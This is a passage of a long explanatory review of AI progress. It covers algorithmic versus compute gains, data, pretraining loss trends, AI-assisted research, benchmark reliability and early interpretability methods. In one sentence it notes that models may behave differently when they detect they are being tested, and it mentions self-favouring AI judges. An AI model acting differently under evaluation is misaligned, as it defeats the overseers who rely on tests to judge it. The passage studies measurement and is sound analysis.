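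Both models can be measured by the compute the old method would need to match them. This is 1 unit for the first model and 10 × 100 = 1,000 units for the second, a 1,000-fold improvement. To divide the credit between the new method and the added compute, we can imagine the company making the two changes in either order. If it changes the method first, this figure rises from 1 to 2, and adding compute then raises it from 2 to 1,000. If it adds compute first, the figure rises from 1 to 100, and changing the method then raises it from 100 to 1,000.

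| Change counted first | Credit to the method | Credit to compute | Method's share (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 2× | 500× | 10% |
| Compute | 10× | 100× | 33% |

Both rows describe the same two models. Instead of choosing one row, one could credit the method with 2×, compute with 100×, and their combination with the remaining 5×. This is more honest, but part of the progress then belongs to neither cause alone.

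*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same difficulty with a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute. A better method may shift the line upwards, which helps equally at every scale, or make it steeper, which helps large models more. Its main estimates assume an upward shift. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the most extreme case, in which an improved algorithm adds nothing until a developer has enough compute to use it.

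The order of counting matters less over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOPs to match the new model, so the new methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3. If the company instead tests both sets of methods at the 2025 scale, the factor is 2.5. The two answers are close because compute only tripled, but they could differ greatly over a decade in which compute grew ten-million-fold.

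Even a year-to-year measure of progress depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise the same. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2× when compared with ordinary transformers. A high measured rate of progress in methods can therefore come from one old invention whose advantage over the baseline grows with compute.

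### How much comes from data

Choosing and cleaning the training photographs is part of the training method, but adding more photographs is a separate factor. Studies of language models often count both as "data".

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. This let them test how a 2019 recipe does with 2025 text, and the reverse. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because they could not fairly compare the losses of models trained on different text.

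At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, newer text improved efficiency 12-fold and newer model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores. At least at this small scale, the credit each gets therefore depends much less on which is counted first than it did in the example above.

Much of the 12-fold gain counts as an improvement in method. The 2019 collection contained about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest collection draws on far more of the web, but its makers also trained a classifier to pick out the pages that most improve a model. Patel and Han do not separate the effect of using more of the web from the effect of better filtering.

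They also doubt that the ratio would hold for large models. Poor text harms a small model more than a large one because the small model has less capacity to spare, and strict filtering leaves so little text that developers have to repeat it many times during training. The comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, which used 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs, is consistent with this doubt, since most of its older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

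Patel and Han think the main achievement of research on models was to make large amounts of compute usable at all, so they warn against concluding that it mattered little. As models grow, gradients can explode or vanish, and memory can run out. A change that prevents these problems may save nothing on a small model but still be the reason a large one trains successfully.

### Whether old methods get a fair test

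A new method looks better than it is if researchers tune it carefully but not the method they compare it with. Nguyen warns that rankings of algorithms change when researchers widen their experiments, and that warning applies to these estimates.

Optimisers are a good example. Researchers long believed that stochastic gradient descent, which takes plain gradient steps computed from small batches of examples, was inherently worse than Adam for transformers. Gundlach and colleagues themselves found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer using stochastic gradient descent with batches of more than 128. But they cite 2025 work by Teodora Srećković and colleagues in which the right settings almost closed the gap. Adam's advantage may be largely that it is easier to tune. This helps an engineer with a deadline, but it is different from needing less compute when both methods are at their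 best.

The same worry applies to the LSTM, on which the largest estimate depends. Gundlach and colleagues tried to treat it fairly. They tuned learning rates the same way for both architectures and used one LSTM layer, which worked better than two at both the smallest and largest sizes they tried. They also removed dropout, a regulariser that randomly switches off parts of the network, and this considerably improved the LSTM's results. But engineers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and few have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap or even change the exponent.

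Both problems exaggerate the benefit of better methods. A poorly tuned baseline inflates each saving, and multiplying overlapping savings inflates the total, by a factor of almost three in the comparison of 21.7 with 7.9. Patel and Han avoided the second problem by training models with the methods combined, and they repeated runs with different random starts to reduce noise.

### The newest models

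These estimates mostly concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave an unusually direct view of this stage at one company. It reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which OpenAI held out from training. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that a model gave to the token that came next.

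GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models, leaving out one internal model. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

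OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, but does not say how much each contributed, so we can't infer that it began finding better methods seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, once OpenAI solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused compute at once. Researchers would then have found the improvements at an ordinary pace, with only the effects arriving together. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have established it.

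The measurements also have weaknesses. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the held-out sample is small and that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Per-token scores for the two models may therefore not be comparable.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from an index that combines many benchmarks:

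| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 scored higher than GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 was larger and predicted text better. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Mowshowitz thinks almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason at length before answering.

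The gains from reasoning models are strong evidence against the idea that progress is only a matter of larger pretraining runs. They are weaker evidence for better methods, because reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning also use compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability when reasoning models appeared. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

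About half of the recent progress in open-weight models, which anyone can download, seems to come from something other than better prediction of text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast over time as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. This figure includes the effects of both better methods and extra compute after pretraining, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' models.

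### Theory, trial and error, and AI-run search

Theory played little part in the largest gain, the transformer. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for machine translation, and designed it partly so that computers could process all the words of a sentence at once. They did not derive it from a theory of why networks generalise. Gundlach and colleagues note that theorists studying scaling laws have tended to emphasise the data, not the architecture, as the source of the exponent. If they are right about the transformer, those theorists gave too little weight to the most valuable improvement of the period.

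Researchers found the better balance between model size and data through measurement, so a better method of inquiry led directly to a better training method. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, fitted scaling laws and advised developers to use extra compute mainly to enlarge their models and less to train on more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Other researchers later traced the earlier advice to the small size of the test models, a count that left out some weights, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The two recipes are nearly the same within the range that Kaplan's group tested but diverge beyond it. The 3.7× saving is hypothetical, though, because nobody knows how many developers followed the earlier advice.

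The public record of the NanoGPT speedrun shows trial and error in detail. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss on standard hardware, and they may change only the training procedure. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements since May 2024 cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain that averages about 4% per improvement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, interviewed two of the most active contributors, who had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

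METR (2026) points out that the record omits those failures. A trick that helps a model with 124 million weights also may not help one a thousand times larger. At least one trick, the optimiser Muon, did carry over to larger models. It entered the speedrun as its third record, and 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* reports that developers of two large models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, adopted it.

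METR also had six AI models try to improve the speedrun, starting from a version that people had already optimised heavily and spending up to $10,000 on each run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. People needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% improvement, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original.

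Newer models inside the companies seem to contribute more. OpenAI credits automation with only a smaller part of the 2026 acceleration, but says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes an investigation at Anthropic in which METR found that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (the range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration.

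Agents that write code and launch jobs let people test more of their own ideas, but this is not the same as agents discovering methods themselves. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as its researchers made more use of Codex, its coding agent. Its available compute had also grown considerably, which may explain part of the increase. METR (2026) cautions that the amount of code produced is a poor guide to research productivity.

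Better training methods explain a substantial part of the gains, but mostly in combination with compute. Researchers have measured modest compute savings directly on small models, but savings by factors in the thousands depend on amounts of compute that only large developers have. Most of these methods came from trial and error and careful measurement. Theory contributed little, and AI systems now run a growing share of the trials.

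## Whether benchmarks and other tests have become better measurements

Engineers who find training methods by trial and error usually rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to tell which trials worked. People also quote benchmark scores to describe what a system can do, and researchers cite them to explain why one system beats another. A test can be good enough for choosing between two methods and still be a poor measure of an ability.

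### Two test sets rebuilt

The best evidence that benchmarks work comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had been tuning classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test pictures for almost ten years. This reuse might have fitted the models to those particular pictures, so the rising scores could have overstated how much the models had improved.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether image classifiers do as well on new test sets made in the same way as the old ones. They drew on the same sources, copied the original instructions to labellers, and collected 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then tested a decade's worth of models, and all of them did worse on the new test sets than on the originals.

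| Benchmark | Model | Old pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best method from before deep networks | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Chance could not explain drops this large, because with 10,000 pictures the margin of error is at most about one percentage point. If the models had adapted to the old pictures, the later ones should have suffered most, since they came out of more rounds of tuning. In fact the better models lost less. On CIFAR-10 the results lay close to a straight line:

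new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

A model that improved from 90% to 95% on the old pictures therefore improved from about 79% to 88% on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, the ImageNet models regained almost all of their original accuracy.

The ranking of the models hardly changed, except among those that had been nearly tied. The network in first place on ImageNet dropped to third, and one that had been 0.4 points behind it took the lead. Accuracy changed much more than the ranking did. On the ImageNet measure that counts a model as correct if the right label is among its five best guesses, the top model's accuracy fell by about as much as the field had gained in five years.

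Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) looked for the same problem in over a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build predictive models. Competitors repeatedly tested their models on one hidden set of examples, and the scores determined a public ranking. A second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. If competitors had been fitting their models to the first set, their scores should have been lower on the second. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* reports little evidence of a substantial drop.

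Part of the reason is that luck grows slowly with the number of attempts. Suppose an engineer picks *k* models in advance and tests them all on *n* pictures. With at least 95% probability, every score is within

√[ln(40*k*) / 2*n*]

of that model's true accuracy. With 10,000 pictures, this margin is 1.4 points for one model and only 3.0 points for a million. But the formula doesn't cover engineers who use earlier scores to decide what to try next, as they nearly always do. Theory didn't guarantee that reusing test sets would be safe, and researchers learned that it mostly was by checking.

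### Rankings outlast scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has used findings like these to build a general account of benchmarks. The newest version is a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2026), and an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems sets out the main argument. Hardt thinks that rankings are the main thing scientists can learn from benchmarks, because accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets.

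Models tend to rank in roughly the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the ImageNet order carries over to many other datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main architectures of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, they got the same ranking. If tomato sorters behave the same way, the engineer can expect the better of two architectures to be better on yellow tomatoes too, but won't know from the ranking whether it will be right 97% or 80% of the time.

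Everyone who competed on ImageNet trained on the same pictures, so a higher score usually meant a better training method. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) accepts Hardt's argument that benchmarks reliably rank models, but limits it to models trained on the same data and to related tasks.

Language models don't meet that condition. Companies train them on huge collections of web text, and outsiders can't tell how much of it resembled a given test. Hardt compares the result to an exam in which a weaker student scores higher by cramming. He recommends giving every model the same practice on the task before testing it, an approach called train-before-test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that open-weight models ranked very differently on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. After each model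 had practised, the two rankings were much more alike.

Another difficulty arises because language models can attempt almost any task, so developers combine many tasks into one ranking. This is like combining votes and has similar paradoxes. Suppose a leaderboard uses each model's average rank over three tasks. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, while model B comes second on the first two and first on the third. A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If someone adds two weak models that lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, A falls to fourth on that task and its average becomes 2. B then takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top contenders.

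Public rankings became harder to trust when the field moved to language models, and train-before-test has restored only some of that trust. Comparisons inside a laboratory are more reliable, because an engineer can still train two models on the same text. The main risk is that the option that does better at a small scale does worse at a large one. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures this risk with "decision accuracy", the share of pairs of training datasets that rank in the same order at both scales. At 80%, one choice in five would be wrong, which an engineer can often tolerate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* argues more generally that builders can use a rough signal, even a partly gamed one, because their mistakes are limited and they chose to take the risk.

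### How large a lead has to be

Suppose a model answers 90% of a benchmark's 500 questions correctly. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary with a different random choice of questions, is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 points. If a rival scores 92% on a separate set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points. Two equally good models would differ by two points or more about a quarter of the time, so the rival's lead may well be noise.

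Usually, though, both models answer the same questions, and then a paired comparison is better. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better, so the engineer looks only at those that one model got right and the other got wrong. The rival's two-point lead means that it won ten more of these than it lost, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many such questions there were.

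| Only the rival is right | Only the first model is right | Standard error of the lead | Probability of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 0.8 points | 3% |
| 40 | 30 | 1.7 points | over 25% |

Pairing helps a lot in the first case, because the two models mostly fail on the same questions, but barely helps in the second, where they fail on different ones.

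The same reasoning applies to *TheoPhysEval*, a recent physics test in which Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations. Without AI, a world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. With web search allowed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. Neither Opus nor Gemini solved the problem that Astra missed, so Astra's lead over Opus comes from three problems that Astra solved and Opus didn't. If the two were equally good, all three problems would favour the same model a quarter of the time. Astra's lead over Gemini comes from 15 problems, which would all favour the same model by luck about once in 16,000 trials.

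Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once in each setting to save time and money, and they warn that a second run could give different scores. The model GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems with web search and 26 without it. An engineer comparing training methods rather than finished models should also repeat the training, because the same method can produce networks of different quality.

Standard errors also assume that nobody chose the score because it was high. Suppose a company privately tests 20 variants of a model on the 500 questions and publishes only the best result. If every variant has a true accuracy of 90% and their errors are unrelated, the best one will typically score a little over 92%. A rival with a true accuracy of 91% that submits once will probably score lower. The company can therefore mislead the leaderboard's readers even if it reports its score honestly. Kaggle's fresh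 final test set guards against this kind of selection, but a public leaderboard with fixed questions does not.

### Whether a test measures the ability in its name

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. A ripeness test for tomato sorters has poor construct validity if it uses only varieties that turn red when ripe, because a sorter could get full marks by detecting redness alone. Nguyen gives a real example from image classifiers, which recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, so their apparent skill at recognising cows depends partly on recognising pasture.

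*Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 recent benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that very few rigorously evaluated what they claimed to test. This is strong evidence that the typical benchmark is poor, but because the review covers only recent work, it can't show whether benchmarks are getting better or worse.

If two tests both validly measure persuasiveness, they should rank models in roughly the same order. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares 15 models on nine such tests. On the eight reliable ones, the average rank correlation between two tests was 0.25 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). Correcting for noise in each test raised it only to 0.29. Most of the agreement came from the weakest models, which nearly every test ranked near the bottom. Among the five models that companies offer over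 the internet, the average correlation was zero, though five models is a very small sample.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a similar result for cybersecurity. Two benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, both ask models to rate how severe software vulnerabilities are and to work out who was behind an attack. Agreement between their rankings of the same ten models was 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attribution on Kendall's τ, which, apart from ties, is

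τ = 2 × (share of pairs in the same order) − 1

The two benchmarks ranked only about 64% and 62% of pairs in the same order, while unrelated rankings would agree on half. The disagreements coincided with differences in scoring, such as how each program extracted the answer from the model's text and whether it accepted an attacker's alternative names. Some apparent differences in skill may therefore come from the scoring software.

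Tests of persuasion are harder to fix because people may mean several different things by the word. If so, no single test could capture them all, and more careful scoring would not help. The same may be true of commonsense reasoning. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models' ranks on a commonsense benchmark differed by six or seven places on average from their ranks on the practical tasks that such benchmarks should help predict.

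A narrower claim is often easier to defend. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) tests models on past Taiwanese examinations. One model scored 97% to 98% on clinical medicine but only 43% to 50% on a group of law subjects, so an average over all subjects would not describe its performance on either. The benchmark reports results for all 148 subjects, which makes it a better measurement than a single figure.

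A good measure of an ability should also change little when someone rewords the question. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) describes a test of seven small models, each with at most seven billion weights. Each question had 20 natural rewordings, and each model answered every version 20 times. Performance varied by 10 to 50 percentage points across the rewordings, enough to distort rankings.

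The best models seem to answer much more consistently. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), researchers asked 29 models 20 factual questions, once neutrally and twice with an irrelevant cue added, and sampled 20 answers to each version. Every frontier model kept to a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions. The test measured consistency, not accuracy, and an added cue may affect answers less than a complete rewording would. But some of the problems caused by wording have probably diminished because models improved, with no change in the tests.

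Researchers are also borrowing more from the study of exams and psychological tests. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies that field's theory of validity to machine learning, and Truong and Koyejo's textbook, *AI Measurement Science* (2026), is meant to replace ad hoc benchmarking with principled measurement. Better tools are available, but Bean and colleagues' review suggests that few benchmark makers had been using them.

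### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. Even a small amount can raise a score meaningfully. If a model can answer 80% of a benchmark's questions unaided but has memorised the answers to a tenth of them, it will score 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 100% = 82%. Those two extra points are as large as many leads developers announce.

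*BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews research showing how test material can remain in training data after developers delete exact matches to the test's wording. Sainz and colleagues documented in 2023 that models had trained directly on popular benchmarks. Yang and colleagues showed the same year that a word-for-word search misses paraphrased questions. For example, a sum about Tom's eleven apples may reappear as one about Anna's eleven pears. In 2024, Matton and colleagues described a less direct route, through datasets that people had derived from a benchmark without copying it exactly.

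Some developers now search more thoroughly for overlap between training data and tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks that meant the same thing in different words. This is much better than matching strings, but it covers one modest set of tasks, and only someone who holds the training data can do it, so customers have to trust a company about whether its model saw the test.

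Writing new questions avoids much of the problem. Chandra and colleagues asked physicists for calculations whose answers were not publicly available, but they couldn't rule out leaks entirely, because some of the physicists had used AI tools while solving the problems. New questions also don't stop a model from drawing on other material it has memorised. Astra and Opus each solved 46 of the 50 problems with web search switched off, although many required detailed formulas from published papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. This is a useful ability, but it means the score partly measures memory rather than reasoning alone.

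### When the answer key is wrong

Chandra and colleagues at first thought that Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they consulted the experts who had written those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, the solutions showed that Astra's answers were right. A later check found that two other problems had not fully specified their conventions, so the graders accepted each convention the agents had used.

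It is easy to calculate how a faulty key distorts scores. Suppose that 5% of the answers in a key to yes-or-no questions are wrong, and that these errors are unrelated to the models' own. A model that is really right 90% of the time will score

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

and one that is right 98% of the time will score about 93%. The better model still comes first, but both scores are too low, the gap has shrunk from eight points to about seven, and a perfect model would get only 95%. Random errors in a key therefore do more damage to claims about how good a model is than to claims about which model is better. This fits Hardt's view, and it may be why Hardt's laboratory can recommend something that sounds careless. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, someone who has only unreliable labellers should collect just one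 label for each example.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. When a typical model got 60% right, a few wrong answers in the key made little difference, but when a model scores near 100%, most of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the key. *TheoPhysEval* shows that people can find and fix such errors, but experts had to check individual problems, which would be hard to do for a benchmark with 14,000 questions.

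Using AI models as judges would be cheaper, but Hardt reports that they are biased in their own favour. People can correct for this bias with some human-labelled answers. However, when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

### Getting the same easy question right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models solve easy problems, whereas most benchmarks measure how hard a problem a model can solve. In one question, the model gets a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front with no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models and have published only about a fifth of the questions, so that developers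 can't train on the rest.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required them to succeed consistently over repeated tries and related variants, these models' average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models' scores fell much further. The least consistent model solved nearly every family of variants at least once, but only about a fifth of them consistently.

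Much of a fall from 97% to 86% could have been predicted from the original score if the second score requires four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, has a probability of 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of being right four times in a row. At 96%, the probability is about 85%. A drop this large can therefore occur without a hidden weakness.

The stricter score is still informative because a model's errors could all fall in a few families. A model that always failed the same 3% of families and never failed the others would score 97% on both measures. The five best models solved every family at least once, so their errors were spread over tasks they could do. Scattered errors make a job harder to automate. If the tomato sorter always failed on one variety, the grower could sort that variety by hand, but if it occasionally fails on any variety,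 the grower has to check every tomato.

The 97% itself is harder to interpret, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. The score therefore doesn't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, where they presumably do better. By contrast, *TheoPhysEval* kept problems that AI could solve to get a representative sample, which is better for estimating how often weaknesses occur but worse for finding them.

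Tests of ability have improved most where their makers wrote new questions, kept them private, repeated the trials and corrected errors in the answer key. Even these tests measure how a model behaves during a test, and it may behave differently in use, especially if it detects that it is being tested.

### Why the score went up

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model on mathematics problems and the model's score rises by 27 points. The model may have learned to reason better, which is the natural explanation, or it may only have become familiar with this kind of exam. Wang and Heckel tried to distinguish between these explanations.

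Wang and Heckel used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that predicts text, and several versions of it that other researchers had trained further to reason. By the published figures, these versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points. Wang and Heckel then trained every model in the same two stages. They first trained it on a single solved problem to teach it the expected format. Then they had it answer the benchmark's questions repeatedly and rewarded it for giving its most common answer to each question, without showing it the correct answers.

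After practice, the average gap almost disappeared, and the base model did better than several versions meant to reason better. One family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead. It had learned by imitating a stronger model, so Wang and Heckel suggest that such training can add something practice does not.

Practising on the test questions could inflate scores, so Wang and Heckel also let models practise on half of one benchmark and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same. A more serious doubt is that the 27-point gap came from other researchers' reports, while the scores after practice came from Wang and Heckel's own runs. The test settings may have differed, which could explain why some of the gap closed. The practice is also a form of training, so the base model may have learned more than just the format.

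The result casts doubt on the explanation that the extra training taught the model to reason. The original gains are still useful, because a user who downloads one of the improved versions gets better answers without any practice, and an engineer choosing between the models would be right to prefer an improved one.

Leaderboards have a similar weakness even when familiarity is not the issue. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines tests in which AI agents make programs run faster, and points out that a rank that depends on the scoring rule doesn't show what kind of progress an agent made. For example, one agent might make all 100 programs run 1.1 times as fast, while another makes a single program run 100 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The second would rank higher by average speed-up (1.99 to 1.10), but the first would rank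 higher by number of programs improved.

Benchmarks have improved least at explaining why models get better, because a score reflects the combined effect of everything that changed. Researchers can learn more by changing one component at a time, as Gundlach and colleagues did with a small transformer. Outsiders have only the scores for a company's newest model, which usually differs from the last in its data, architecture, compute and amount of practice all at once.

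## Whether looking inside models has become a reliable method

A benchmark score doesn't show how a model reached its answers. For example, a tomato sorter that detects redness can score as well as one that detects ripeness. Interpretability researchers try to tell such models apart by studying their internal workings. They can repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number in a network, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, but working out what the numbers mean is hard.

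Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features, the variables that researchers look for, with subatomic particles, because researchers posit both to explain things they can see. The dispute about realism therefore also applies to features, which may really be in the model or may only be a convenient way to summarise it.

### Attribution maps and probes

An attribution map shows which parts of an input most affect the output. In the simplest kind, the computer calculates the slope of the output for each pixel, much as it calculates the slope of the loss for each weight during training. If making one pixel slightly redder raises the probability of "ripe" from 0.800 to 0.801, and changing another pixel does nothing, the first appears bright on the map and the second dark. A bright patch over the fruit would suggest that the network isn't using the leaves. It wouldn't show whether the network detects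 ripeness or redness, because both are in the same place.

A map can also look convincing when it has little to do with what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and drew the maps again. Since the random network had learned nothing, its maps should have looked different. Maps from some popular methods hardly changed and tended to trace the outlines of objects in the picture. Maps made from plain gradients passed the test. The check is easy to run, and researchers have since applied the same idea to newer techniques.

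A probe looks for information inside the network. When the sorter processes a photograph, each inner layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. The engineer records these for many photographs and trains a small classifier to predict some property from them, such as whether the lamps were on. A linear probe computes

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

where **h** is the list of activations, **w** and *b* are numbers the engineer fits, and σ is a function that turns any score into a probability. If the probe works on new photographs, the layer holds information about the lamps. The network may still ignore that information when it sorts tomatoes.

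### Separating a cause from a correlate

To find out what the network uses, researchers change its activations and watch the output. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and let the calculation continue.

Suppose that ripe tomatoes in the training photographs are both redder and larger than unripe ones. One of the sorter's inner units, A, equals 1 for red tomatoes and 0 for green ones. Another, B, equals 1 for large tomatoes and 0 for small ones. A probe on either unit would separate ripe from unripe perfectly. The engineer doesn't know that the network's answer is σ(4A − 2). The engineer runs the network on a small green tomato and replaces one unit's value at a time with its value for a ripe tomato.

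| Run | A | B | Probability of "ripe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small green tomato | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| Same tomato, with B copied from a ripe one | 0 | 1 | 12% |
| Same tomato, with A copied from a ripe one | 1 | 0 | 88% |

Unit A affects the answer, while unit B is only correlated with it. The engineer could have read this from the weights in a network this small, but in a large one a unit's effect passes through many layers.

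Patching can miss causes too. Suppose the answer were σ(4 × max(A, B) − 2), so that either unit alone is enough. If the engineer shows the network a ripe tomato and switches off one unit at a time, the answer stays at 88% both times, and the engineer might conclude that neither unit matters. Patching also doesn't show what a unit responds to. To learn whether A detects redness or ripeness, the engineer still has to show the network a yellow tomato.

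Probing and patching have also given different results in language models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, the first line of a rhyming couplet. In all three families, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, and it worked better in larger models. But when Ma and Rui patched the activations there, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to depend on them. They report that the largest Qwen and Llama models kept relying on the last word of the first line, so the probe's success didn't show that those models were planning the rhyme at the line break.

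### Sparse autoencoders

Probes detect only the features researchers think to look for. Researchers also want to discover features they didn't expect, but examining single units is a poor way to do this because many units respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks represent each feature as a direction in the space of activations, and that these directions overlap, so a network can store more features than it has units.

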